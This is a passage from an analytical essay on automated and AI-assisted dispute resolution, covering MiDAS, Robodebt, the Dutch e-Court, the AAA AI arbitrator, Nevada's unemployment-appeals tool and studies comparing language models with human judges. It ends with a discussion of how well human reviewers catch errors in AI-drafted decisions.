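| Won outright | About 114% |
| Lost | Above 108%, but below the winners |
| Waited more than six weeks | Lower than before the dispute |

For a buyer who had spent $300 before, the gap between 108% and 114% comes to $18. A long wait apparently drove buyers away, though losing did not. Rule says buyers had also told the company they would rather lose quickly than wait.

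Rule calls the comparison a backward-looking A/B test, but the buyers were not assigned to groups at random, as they would be in a real A/B test. People who file a complaint may be the ones who plan to keep using the site, and the slow cases, which made up less than 1% of accounts, may have been the nastiest. Rule was also running a company that sold dispute resolution software when he published the results.

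Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence about defendants in court. A buyer who feels cheated can shop elsewhere, so her continued spending is some evidence that she accepts the system, but a defendant has no such choice. The data also cover only buyers, and the seller often pays for a wrong refund. A marketplace can reduce the seller's loss by funding refunds itself. Rule found that it could easily raise satisfaction scores by paying out more claims or by declaring nobody at fault. A court has no such fund, so every dollar it mistakenly awards to one party comes from the other.

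### Convictions without a magistrate

A guilty plea also removes most disputes about the facts, if the person understands what she is admitting. Section 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* allows automatic online convictions in England and Wales on that basis. A defendant who intends to plead guilty receives an electronic offer. If she accepts it, she is automatically convicted and owes a standard penalty, without a magistrate looking at the case.

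The *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980*, as amended, limits automatic online conviction to adults and companies, and to minor offences that do not carry a prison sentence. The government must also name each offence in regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve. The power took effect in November 2023, and the government proposed its first list the next month. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum* gives three offences: travelling by train without a valid ticket, travelling by tram without one, and rod fishing without a licence. But UK Parliament's *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023), a timeline of the regulations, shows that the government withdrew them on 23 January 2024. No later list appears to have replaced them, so the power seems never to have been used.

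The withdrawn plan had sensible protections. Defendants could choose a magistrate instead, and they could change their minds during a short cooling-off period. The Ministry of Justice also intended to publish how many did so. That figure would have been easy to collect and a warning sign that people were accepting convictions they had not understood.

One weakness was that the standard penalty would have been the same for everyone, whereas magistrates take a defendant's means into account when they set a fine. In a 2016 consultation, one respondent in five opposed the idea, some because no judge would be involved. According to Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’*, the ministry replied that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm". The reply is fair in that ministers would set the penalty in advance, but software would still apply it to each person.

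Kent Law Society worried that fare evasion was the wrong offence to start with, and a 2022 case supports that concern. *Industrial-scale prosecution*, a report for the charity Transform Justice (Gibbs, 2025), describes how a passenger, Sarah Hodgson, told the court that the train company had misread the law. The company's representative could not answer her, and the prosecution was withdrawn. The point would not have come up if she had only been asked on a screen whether she wanted to plead guilty.

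Most minor offences in England and Wales go through the single justice procedure, in which one magistrate decides the case in private from written papers. Gibbs counts 780,383 such prosecutions in 2024. In 73% of them, or about 570,000, the defendant entered no plea. The notice comes by ordinary post with no proof of receipt. Defendants have three weeks to reply and get no reminder. Magistrates nearly always convict those who don't reply. According to the courts service's own data, people on lower incomes are more likely to be prosecuted and less likely to respond.

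Automatic conviction would be safer than the existing procedure in one respect, because it requires the defendant to agree. Software could not convict a defendant who never opened the letter, though a magistrate still could under the existing procedure.

The existing procedure also shows that human approval helps little when the person sees only the same data. In 2026 a magistrate convicted a pensioner of having an uninsured car on 6 February, although she had written to the court that she believed her insurance ran until the end of March. Irish Legal News reported that the licensing agency would seek to overturn the conviction if it turned out to result from an error in the registration on her policy. Magistrates can also miss errors in the rule. In August 2024 the chief magistrate declared a set of rail fare convictions void because train companies had used the single justice procedure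 for offences it did not cover. Magistrates had dealt with all the affected cases, which officials estimated at about 74,000.

### Debt awards at the Dutch e-Court

In a debt claim, the creditor supplies nearly all the facts, and the debtor may never have agreed to any of them. The law article *e-Court* reports that e-Court, a private arbitration service in the Netherlands, handled 20,000 such claims in 2017 and that the number was expected to double the next year. *The robot judge of e-Court* (De Ruiter, 2018) reports that most Dutch health insurers named the service in their standard terms and used it against customers who had not paid their bills. Both sides handled the case online, and an arbitrator signed the award, though the press called the system a robot judge. Dutch law gave customers a month to choose an ordinary court instead, but this helped only those who read the notice.

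e-Court almost always allowed the claims. This does not show that it was biased, because most people who get a bill from their health insurer probably owe it, and ordinary courts also grant most undefended claims. What matters more is whether anyone checked the parts of the claim that a silent customer would not challenge. European consumer law requires courts to look for unfair contract terms themselves, even if the consumer says nothing. According to a parliamentary paper published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publisher, it was unknown how far e-Court did this or applied the rules on collection costs.

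Fixed rules would suit the second of these checks well. The legal maximum for collection costs is normally 15% of the first €2,500 of a debt, with a minimum of €40. An insurer claiming an unpaid €300 premium can add at most €45, and a program could strike out anything above that more reliably than a busy judge.

e-Court could not enforce its own awards. A creditor first needed permission from a state court, which made only a brief check, and until early 2018 most awards went to a single court, in Overijssel. In January 2018 journalists from Investico published an investigation called "Vonnis te koop", or "Judgment for sale", which prompted the questions recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Van Nispen en Jasper van Dijk* (2018), a paper from the lower house of parliament. The same month Frits Bakker, who chaired the Council for the Judiciary, criticised e-Court for a lack of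 impartiality and transparency. Only four months earlier he had predicted that most lawsuits could one day be handled automatically.

The courts decided to ask the Supreme Court how to treat the awards, and e-Court suspended its services. An insurer has little use for an award it may be unable to enforce. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the minister said he would wait for the Supreme Court's view. Some Dutch legal scholars argued that the critics had shown no breach of the right to a fair trial. The dispute was about who controlled the service and what it checked, and both sides would have learned more if independent judges had reviewed a few hundred awards.

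### MiDAS: treating a mismatch as fraud

The worst documented failures of fixed rules come from public benefits, where the state supplied the facts, wrote the rule and collected the money. Michigan's unemployment agency was under financial pressure after the 2008 crisis. Unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3%, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan Ford School, 2024). In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud and rule on it.

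MiDAS compared claimants' reports to the agency with employers' reports. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped using when her benefits ended. If she did not reply within about ten days, the system found that she had committed fraud. Claimants who sued also described a rule that spread an employer's quarterly wage report evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March would then appear to have earned wages while claiming. The agency demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took tax refunds and wages to collect it.

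Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which neither a mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire proves. When fraud is rare, most of the people the rule flags can be innocent, even if it catches every fraud. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and that the rule flags all of them along with 10% of the honest claimants. It then flags 1,000 guilty people and 9,900 innocent ones, so 91% of its accusations are false.

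These invented figures are close to the real result. According to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017), MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and an initial state review found a 93% error rate. The system averaged about 2,200 cases a month. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* adds that the 93% applies to findings no human had reviewed.

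The agency's fuller review, finished in August 2017, found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. The error rate was much lower with staff involved, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still very high.

People who had lost money exposed the problem through lawsuits in 2015, with help from lawyers and, in one case, the United Auto Workers union. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in 2016 that appeals had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of cases, and that poor notices had kept people from appealing in time. MiDAS had also searched records going back six years, so some people had to explain wages from 2007.

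A settlement in 2017 required the agency to notify people of an accusation and give them time to respond. Compensation came much later. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) announced a $20 million deal in the case of Grant Bauserman and others. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reported that a judge gave final approval 15 months later. The deal covered only people whose assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, and a news report in the AI Incident Database put their number at about 8,100. That comes to an average of about $2,470 each before legal fees.

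### Robodebt: the right income in the wrong weeks

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with better data. From 2016, its welfare agency automatically compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. The tax figures were generally accurate, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, and a yearly total does not show when someone earned the money. If someone did not provide payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier, the system divided the yearly total by 26 and assumed equal earnings in every fortnight.

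In the example below, a woman works for half the year and is unemployed for the other half. The benefit is simplified to A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | Earned A$2,000 each, claimed nothing | Earned A$1,000 each |
| Last 13 fortnights | Earned nothing, received A$500 each | Earned A$1,000 each, so was entitled to only A$50 |
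| Overpayment | None | 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and the tax office recorded her income correctly, but the rule creates a debt of A$5,850. The rule is accurate only for people with steady earnings, so it was most likely to make mistakes about casual and seasonal workers, who move on and off benefits most often.

Robodebt's error rate depends on what counts as an error. In early 2017 officials acknowledged that about one in five people who got a first letter owed nothing once they had explained. The legal problem was much wider. Average income did not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, so debts that depended on it had no lawful basis, even if some of the people had been overpaid. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected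 A$751 million of it.

Complaints and press reports began within months of the launch. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts from 2017, but the agency neither appealed those decisions nor stopped averaging. It did not concede until November 2019, in a test case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for Deanna Amato. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million in further compensation.

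### What carries over to ordinary disputes

Governments used MiDAS and Robodebt to accuse people who depended on government support, so the two systems are poor models for a dispute between a customer and a shop. A private claimant has to persuade a separate body before it can take anyone's wages. The systems' error rates do not apply to private disputes either, because most people whose records fail to match are honest, whereas most people sued for an unpaid loan probably owe something, so a program that granted every debt claim would be wrong far less than 85% of the time.

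The treatment of silence does carry over. Both systems turned a missing reply into a finding against the person, as a default judgment does, and people failed to reply for many of the same reasons. In both, the agency also held the data, and the person had to disprove it with old documents she might not have kept. A lender that submits thousands of claims from one faulty database would put defendants in the same position. The delay carries over too. Both agencies collected money for years while people won their cases one at a time, because nobody treated a reversed decision as a reason to check the rule.

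### Smaller traffic fines in California

Traffic fines in California do not vary with income. MyCitations, a free tool that the state's courts launched in 2019, lets people ask for a lower fine online. The defendant looks up her ticket and enters her income and any public benefits she receives. The software then recommends an order based on settings that each court has chosen, and the court reviews the recommendation and decides. Before MyCitations, she usually had to appear in person or send in a paper form.

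California Courts reports more than 470,000 requests for reductions by the end of 2025. Courts granted nearly 79% of them, cutting more than $115 million in total, and the average amount owed fell from $499 to $233. About 62% of requests came from people with household incomes at or below 125% of the federal poverty level, or $40,188 for a family of four in 2025. A household with $150 a month left after basic costs would need over three months to pay $499, and about a month and a half to pay $233.

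MyCitations reached many people whom the older methods had missed. The Judicial Council of California reported that 54 courts received 8,799 requests by other routes in the year to June 2024. MyCitations received 136,497 in calendar 2024 and around 205,000 in 2025. Still, its 2024 total was only about five requests for every 100 infraction cases filed in a year. Many of the other drivers could afford to pay, but some surely could not and had never heard of the tool.

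People who owe less are also more likely to pay. In about 26,000 cases, the share of fines paid in full rose by roughly ten percentage points with each $100 off the fine, from around 20% for fines above $500 to over 70% for those of $100 or less. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Report to the Legislature*, a summary of earlier results, puts the full repayment rate at 61% for people who got a reduction and 29% for people who did not. Neither comparison used random assignment, and people who are denied a reduction may differ in other ways from those who get one.

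A higher payment rate also does not necessarily mean more revenue. If 30% of people pay a $499 fine in full and 57% pay a $233 one, which fits the courts' rough trend, the average collected per person falls from about $150 to $133. The stronger argument for the tool is that courts collect a similar sum while leaving far fewer people with a debt they cannot pay.

MyCitations uses the same kind of data as MiDAS, but its mistakes are much less dangerous. The facts come from the person who wants help, and if the software recommends too little, she can apply again when her circumstances change. If she never uses it, she still owes the original fine. A mistake in her favour costs the state a few hundred dollars.

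### When fixed rules are accurate

| System | Main source of the facts | If the other person says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace refund for a missing parcel | The carrier's tracking record | The seller may have to refund the buyer |
| Automatic online conviction (unused) | The prosecutor, with the defendant's agreement | No automatic conviction |
| e-Court | The creditor | An award, normally for the creditor |
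| MiDAS | Employers' reports | A finding of fraud |
| Robodebt | Annual tax records | A debt based on average income |
| MyCitations | The person asking for help | The original fine stands |

Fixed rules are most accurate when a third party recorded the decisive facts, or both parties accept them, and when the law depends on things that can be entered in a form, such as a date, a sum or a delivery scan. A form entry cannot capture whether a builder worked with reasonable care. The amount in dispute is a poor guide to whether fixed rules suit a case, because a £40 dispute over a badly cut hedge needs more judgment than a £4,000 invoice that both sides agree is unpaid.

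A court can test a rule before using it by running it on several hundred old cases in which both sides appeared and a judge found the facts. The sample should include people with unstable circumstances, such as casual workers and people who recently moved. A few casual workers' files would have revealed the fault in Robodebt. Testing only on default judgments would be nearly worthless, because the rule would agree with decisions that nobody had contested.

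The test has to be repeated when someone changes the rule. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes legally requiring American agencies that use AI to go through new procedure when an update to a system amounts to changing the rule it applies. The idea applies equally to simpler software. For example, replacing fortnightly income with an average changes who owes money, even though it may look like a technical adjustment.

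The safest use of fixed rules in debt cases is to refuse orders, not grant them. Software can reject claims that are too old, lack a contract or add excessive costs, and send the rest to a person. A lender whose valid claim is rejected finds out at once and has staff who can correct the file, but a person wrongly ordered to pay may not find out until money is taken from their wages. Individual claimants should get help correcting rejected claims.

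## Deciding with language models

A language model can handle disputes that cannot be settled by fixed rules. Given a homeowner's complaint about a badly cut hedge and the gardener's reply, it can compare the two accounts, find what their contract requires and write a reasoned decision. But it has no list of conditions that a court could publish or a critic could check for omissions. Anyone evaluating such a system has to rely on tests of its decisions and on the person who checks its drafts.

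### From submissions to a signed award

The AAA's AI arbitrator became available on 3 November 2025, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It handles claims of up to $25,000. Suppose a roofing firm claims $18,000 from a builder, who replies that the roof was late and leaks, and both agree to use the system. The service's own web page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, and the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describe what happens next:

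1. The roofer uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software writes a description of each item, which the roofer can correct. The builder then files its response.
2. The software lists possible conflicts of interest, and the AAA assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either side can object.
3. The software summarises the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. Both sides check the summary and comment on it.
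4. The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, and confirms how the software should structure its analysis.
5. The software analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
6. The software drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it where necessary, signs it and issues it.

The parties can catch the software misreading the completion date in the contract. But they never see the issue analysis or the draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch it giving the lateness clause too much weight. The final award will not show whether she changed the draft.

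The arbitrator at least gets involved before she sees a proposed result, whereas the judges in Taiwan's pilot started from a complete draft ruling. How much this helps depends on step 5, because the case is largely decided once the analysis includes findings that the roofer missed the deadline and caused the leak.

The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*. This training should help it with disputes involving roofers and builders. A version for consumer disputes would need to be trained on other awards. If companies had lawyers in most of those cases and customers did not, the software could learn to treat a lawyer's way of arguing as a sign of a good case.

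### Savings before the first award

On its website, the AAA advertises costs 35–45% lower and decisions 20–25% faster with its AI arbitrator than in its traditional documents-only arbitration, which is already cheap. Its other statements do not quite match these figures. Before the launch, its chief executive projected savings of 30–50% in cost and 25–30% in time, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* gives 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40–50%, which is about twice the advertised time savings.

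The website attributes its figures to "early results", but the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote in May 2026 that the AAA tool had not issued its first award as of March. The reported savings must at first have come from testing, which cannot show how long real parties take to reply or how carefully a real arbitrator reads.

Quinn Emanuel attributed the lack of awards partly to the need for both sides to consent. A claimant wants a quick ruling, but a builder who owes $18,000 may be content to wait. The same problem would arise in consumer debt, so a provider under pressure to find cases may be tempted to get consent through standard contract terms.

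As of July 2026, the tool still took only two-party construction cases, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained*. The AAA's descriptions of the service don't include the number of cases. The AAA plans to extend the tool next to disputes between health insurers and the hospitals or doctors who bill them. These disputes are numerous and often small, and both sides are repeat players. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA eventually expects to cover consumer and employment disputes, which would be the tool's first cases in which one side is usually a company and the other a person on her own.

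In March 2026 the AAA also announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same software to predict the outcome from one party's submission. A party can use it to find weak points in its case before filing. In consumer disputes this could favor repeat players. A lender could test 50 versions of its standard claim and use the best one against thousands of customers, while a customer who made the same effort would benefit in only one case. The AAA could reduce this advantage by limiting the number of trial runs and giving individuals free access.

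Some vendors, including the makers of Arbitrus, market systems that they say decide cases without a human arbitrator. Because this is the vendor's own claim, a business considering Arbitrus should ask for tests by someone outside the company.

### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

Nevada's employment agency uses a similar division of labour for people who have much less choice. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee hears both sides' evidence. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the hearing now takes place on Zoom, and a Google system reads the transcript, compares it with the law and similar cases, and recommends a decision. The referee then checks the recommendation and signs.

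| | AAA's AI arbitrator | Nevada's appeals tool |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | A construction business | A person who has lost a job |
| Consent | Both sides must agree | The agency does not need it |
| Oral hearing | None | Before a human referee |
| Parties' check on the software's summary | Yes | None in the published accounts |
| Who signs | An arbitrator | The referee |

A Nevada claimant has one advantage over a party before the AAA, because she can explain in her own words why she left her job and the referee can ask her questions. But unlike the AAA party, she does not get to check the summary of her case. If the software records that she resigned, when she said her manager told her to resign or be fired, she cannot correct it before the decision. The agency could send her a one-page summary with a phone number and a few days to reply. It should not treat silence as agreement, since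 many people will not reply in time.

In *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation reported decisions up to 75% faster and "significantly improved" consistency with its AI tool for unemployment appeals. These results cannot describe live cases, because in March 2026 the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and expected to start using it within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. An opinion column in The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*, later reported that the agency had rolled out the tool and that claimants could not opt out.

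Testing showed that the software sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to take information from some documents. The agency's director said both faults had been fixed, but that teaching the tool to decide accurately was taking much longer than expected.

The $2.6 million project requires the software to be right 90% of the time, as judged by state workers. In 1,000 appeals, it could produce 100 wrong drafts and still meet the contract. It is unclear whether this is worse than referees working alone, because the published accounts don't include their error rate. The 90% requirement also doesn't distinguish between wrongly denying benefits and wrongly granting them. A wrongful denial can leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a wrongful grant costs the state money it can usually better afford to lose. A contract could set a separate, stricter limit for wrongful denials.

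The time savings depend on the case. The Nevada Independent reports that writing a decision without AI takes 10 minutes to several hours. The software takes about five minutes, and the referee's review takes another 10 to 30.

| Time to write the decision by hand | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15–35 minutes | 5–25 minutes longer |
| 1 hour | 15–35 minutes | 25–45 minutes saved |
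| 3 hours | 15–35 minutes | Roughly 2½ hours saved |

A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* argued that the tool saves time only if the review is very cursory. On the agency's numbers, that is right for simple appeals, where proper review takes up all the time saved. The tool could save plenty of time on long appeals, but these also have the most evidence to check, so a referee who spends no more than 30 minutes on one may miss something. The agency might do best to leave simple decisions to referees and use the tool in long cases, with an hour or more for review.

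### Tests against human judges

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, tested language models on experiments that other scholars had run on judges. Those scholars had written the cases so that they knew what the law required in each version.

For the first test, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, used an appeal, based on a real war crimes trial, that 31 American federal judges had already decided. Each judge had read one of four versions, in which the defendant either showed remorse or mocked the tribunal, and an earlier ruling either supported his conviction or pointed towards overturning it. Posner and Saran gave each version to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 25 times. They had to summarise the longest documents because the model could not take them whole.

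| Share upholding the conviction | Judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier ruling supported conviction | 65% | 98% |
| Earlier ruling pointed to reversal | 86% | About 76% |

These shares follow from the differences that Posner and Saran report. The judges upheld the conviction more often when precedent was against it, which is probably an accident of the small sample. GPT-4o upheld it less often when precedent was against it, but still did so in about three-quarters of those cases. Its decisions matched the earlier ruling only about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for the judges. Departing from that ruling was not strictly a mistake, because it was persuasive rather than binding.

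The difference was largest when precedent supported convicting a remorseful defendant. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while 40% of the judges did. Telling the model to take sympathy into account did not make it more lenient towards this defendant.

The second test used a more ordinary case and newer models. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reused an experiment in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law governed a car accident. The injured passenger had suffered $750,000 of pain, scarring and similar losses. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law capped it at $250,000. Half the versions used a clear rule from Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others used a looser standard from South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The experiment's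 designers took that to be the state where both people lived.

Posner and Saran ran each of the eight versions 25 times on GPT-5, and repeated the test on other models.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law, as the experiment defined it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
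| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The gap between the best models and the judges depends partly on what counts as an error. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer, and they quote a judge who gave sensible reasons for choosing the place of the accident. If such decisions were legitimate, the judges made fewer errors than the table shows. They gave the answer counted as correct about 77% of the time averaged over the four Wyoming versions, where the rule was clear, and 45% of the time for South Dakota. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Even so, GPT-5 made no mistakes on the clear rule, and the judges made quite a few.

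GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule. It probably applied the law of the couple's home state regardless of its instructions. A court that had tested it only on South Dakota cases would have given it a perfect score. Anyone buying such a system should therefore include test cases in which the most common answer is wrong.

Neither experiment resembles a dispute over a deposit, and in both, lawyers or researchers had written the arguments. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) comes closer in subject. In that study, people and chatbots drafted a judgment in an invented consumer complaint, and the chatbots scored higher on several measures of drafting. This is good evidence that a model can produce a competent-looking judgment, but the facts were already settled, whereas small claims often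 depend on whether a payment or a promise was ever made. None of these studies used real small claims, so their accuracy figures may not hold in a debt court.

Where the law leaves room for argument, the choice of model may matter more than its accuracy. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which researchers asked five models whether someone should break a contract to take a better offer if the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice, not deciding cases, but a court choosing between vendors could still be choosing between two views of contract law without noticing. If a lender's contract names the provider, the lender makes that choice instead of the court.

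### Strict rules and a sympathetic debtor

In one version of the accident case, the accident happened in Kansas and the case was in Wyoming, so the rule clearly required the cap. When the injured passenger was more sympathetic than the driver, only a third of the judges applied it, and the rest would have given her an extra $500,000. When the driver was more sympathetic, all the judges applied it. GPT-5 applied the cap every time. This example only illustrates what could be at stake for a sympathetic party, because on average fewer than eight judges saw each version and the experiment as a whole found no clear effect of sympathy.

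A judge who bends a rule helps one party and harms the other. Whether poorer people gain depends on which rules the judge bends and for whom.

Many rules protect debtors, such as time limits and the duty to prove who owns the account. A model that always applied them would help people who never appear and those who come across badly in person.

Other rules favour the lender, which wrote the contract. Suppose a woman files her answer two days late because she was in hospital, or faces $400 in late fees on a $500 loan. A magistrate might accept the late answer or refuse to enforce the fees, while a strict model might hold her to the deadline and the contract. If the law allows extensions for good cause or forbids grossly unfair terms, the strict model would be no more faithful to the law than the magistrate, because the exception is part of the law. GPT-5's results suggest that good models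 can apply such standards when the materials set them out, but a debtor without a lawyer may not know that the exception exists, so the system would have to look for it without being asked.

Changing a model's instructions may not make it balance law and justice sensibly. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide justly, whereas people balanced the two. Stronger models have since replaced all three and may do better. If they don't, one sentence in a court's instructions could cause every hardship case to be decided the same way.

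It is safer to put the exceptions into the law or the court's own guidance, where people can argue about them. For example, the guidance could say that a stay in hospital excuses a late answer, or require a human to decide any case in which a party mentions illness, homelessness or a risk of eviction. Having a human decide these cases also covers hardships that nobody foresaw.

Posner and Saran are wary of treating strictness as a virtue. They infer that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the human judges in the war crimes experiment, because it decided much as law students did and few people would want students to replace judges. The inference is not very strong, because students might do better than judges at a narrow task and worse at the rest of the job. It also takes experienced federal judges as the standard, whereas a person sued for $1,800 is more likely to get a default judgment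 that nobody has read closely. A careful law student would do considerably better than that.

Posner and Saran can imagine AI resolving some low-stakes disputes by applying rules mechanically, subject to review by human judges. Whether the rules can be applied mechanically matters more than whether the stakes are low, as it does for simpler software.

### Spelling, dialect and borrowed polish

In a debt court, the lender's claim is usually tidy and complete. The defendant may write from her phone, "i sent them 600 in march and they never put it down". A magistrate would probably ask what she meant, but software might summarise her message as "the defendant accepts the debt but alleges an undocumented payment". That is a possible reading, but she never accepted the debt, and the word "undocumented" may count against her even if she has the bank statement at home.

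Wording may affect a model's decisions. Posner and Saran cite research by Waldon and colleagues that found models often gave markedly different answers to legal questions after slight changes in wording. They also cite Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked models which side should win in invented disputes and found that some answered up to half of the questions inconsistently, even when the wording was identical. These results concern older models. GPT-5 gave the same decisions when Posner and Saran changed its instructions, though they did not rewrite one side's argument in poor English.

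A chatbot may help a debtor who is the weaker writer by turning her message into a clear statement that she disputes $600 of the claim and asking her to attach proof. It can also hurt her by inventing legal citations, which she has no easy way to check. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, notes that courts increasingly receive filings with citations invented by AI, and that some have imposed sanctions. If the court's software treats a false citation as a sign of dishonesty, the debtor may lose an argument that was sound without it.

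Before a court uses a system, it can test whether writing style affects the decisions. It could take 300 old cases and prepare four versions of each defendant's statement with the same facts: the original, one with the spelling corrected, one in a regional dialect and one polished by a chatbot. It should run the original twice to see how often the result changes by chance. Suppose the winner never changes between the two identical runs, but chatbot polishing changes the winner in 12 cases, 11 of them in the defendant's favour. Polishing would then decide about 4% of cases, or about 800 a year in a court that hears 20,000 such cases annually.

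The easiest remedy is for the software to ask questions. If a statement mentions a payment, the software should ask for the date, the amount and any proof before anyone decides the case. One advantage of a language model over fixed rules is that it can ask questions its designers didn't think of beforehand. A court loses this advantage if it uses the model only to write decisions faster.

### What the reviewer can catch

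The AAA and Nevada both respond to concerns about error by noting that a person signs the decision. Courts review arbitration awards only narrowly, so in the AAA's system that person is often the last one who can correct a mistake. Whether human review makes people feel more fairly treated is a separate question from whether it catches errors.

There is little direct evidence on how well people review a language model's drafts. In Michigan's MiDAS system, 44% of fraud findings were wrong even when staff had played some part, so human involvement is little guarantee of accuracy. But MiDAS was not a language model, and not all of its staff reviewed finished drafts. Most claims about Nevada are predictions. Skip Daly, a state senator, told The Nevada Independent that people get used to such a tool and then "get comfortable with it". Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada,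 Las Vegas, also expected reviewers to trust it too much.

The public descriptions of the two systems omit the most useful number, how often reviewers change the result. This number can show that review is failing, even if nobody examines individual cases. If 10% of drafts are wrong and reviewers change only 2% of all drafts, 80 wrong decisions in every 1,000 get through even if every change corrects an error.

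Reviewers can make correct drafts wrong, so a high rate of changes does not prove good review either. The next table starts with 1,000 drafts, 100 of them wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong decisions issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs almost everything | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Checks quickly | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| Checks carefully | 80 | 9 | 29 |

With these invented figures, the careful reviewer leaves fewer than a third as many errors as the one who signs off on almost everything, yet both systems could be described as having "human oversight".

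Well-written drafts make the reviewer's job harder. When a tired magistrate decides wrongly, the decision may contain a visible gap, but a language model usually gives fluent reasons for whatever it decides. Posner said in his lecture that it was unclear whether the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. A reviewer can check from the draft alone whether its argument makes sense, but she has to open the case file to find evidence the draft left out, such as a bank statement.

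An hour of testimony produces a transcript of around 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read. A Nevada referee who conducted the hearing already knows something about the case, so ten minutes may be enough to review the draft decision if she signs it the next day. Ten minutes is probably too little if she signs three weeks and 60 hearings later, or if a colleague signs for her. The agency should set the review time by the length of the file and keep the referee's own hearing notes with the draft.

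Time limits also affect good judges. In the war crimes experiment, 31 federal judges had about an hour to decide a difficult case, and three of them wrote reasons that contradicted the result they had chosen. Posner and Saran found no such contradictions by GPT-4o. Software could therefore be useful for checking people's decisions for contradictions, even if people also review its decisions.

Reviewers also need real authority to disagree. A referee who must write a memo when she rejects a draft, but not when she accepts one, will accept doubtful drafts on busy days. The agency could require a short reason for either choice. It should also exclude the drafts she changes from her productivity score, since reversing a draft carefully takes longer than signing it.

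Whether referees see the draft before deciding also matters. The agency could have them decide one appeal in ten, chosen at random, before seeing the draft. If they sided with the claimant in 35% of these cases but only 25% of the others, that would suggest that the drafts were making referees more likely to deny appeals. To distinguish a gap of that size reliably from chance, the agency would need about 200 decisions made without the draft, and so about 2,000 appeals in all. The agency could also add drafts with deliberate errors to the queue and count how many the referees catch, provided that someone removes those drafts before they reach a claimant.

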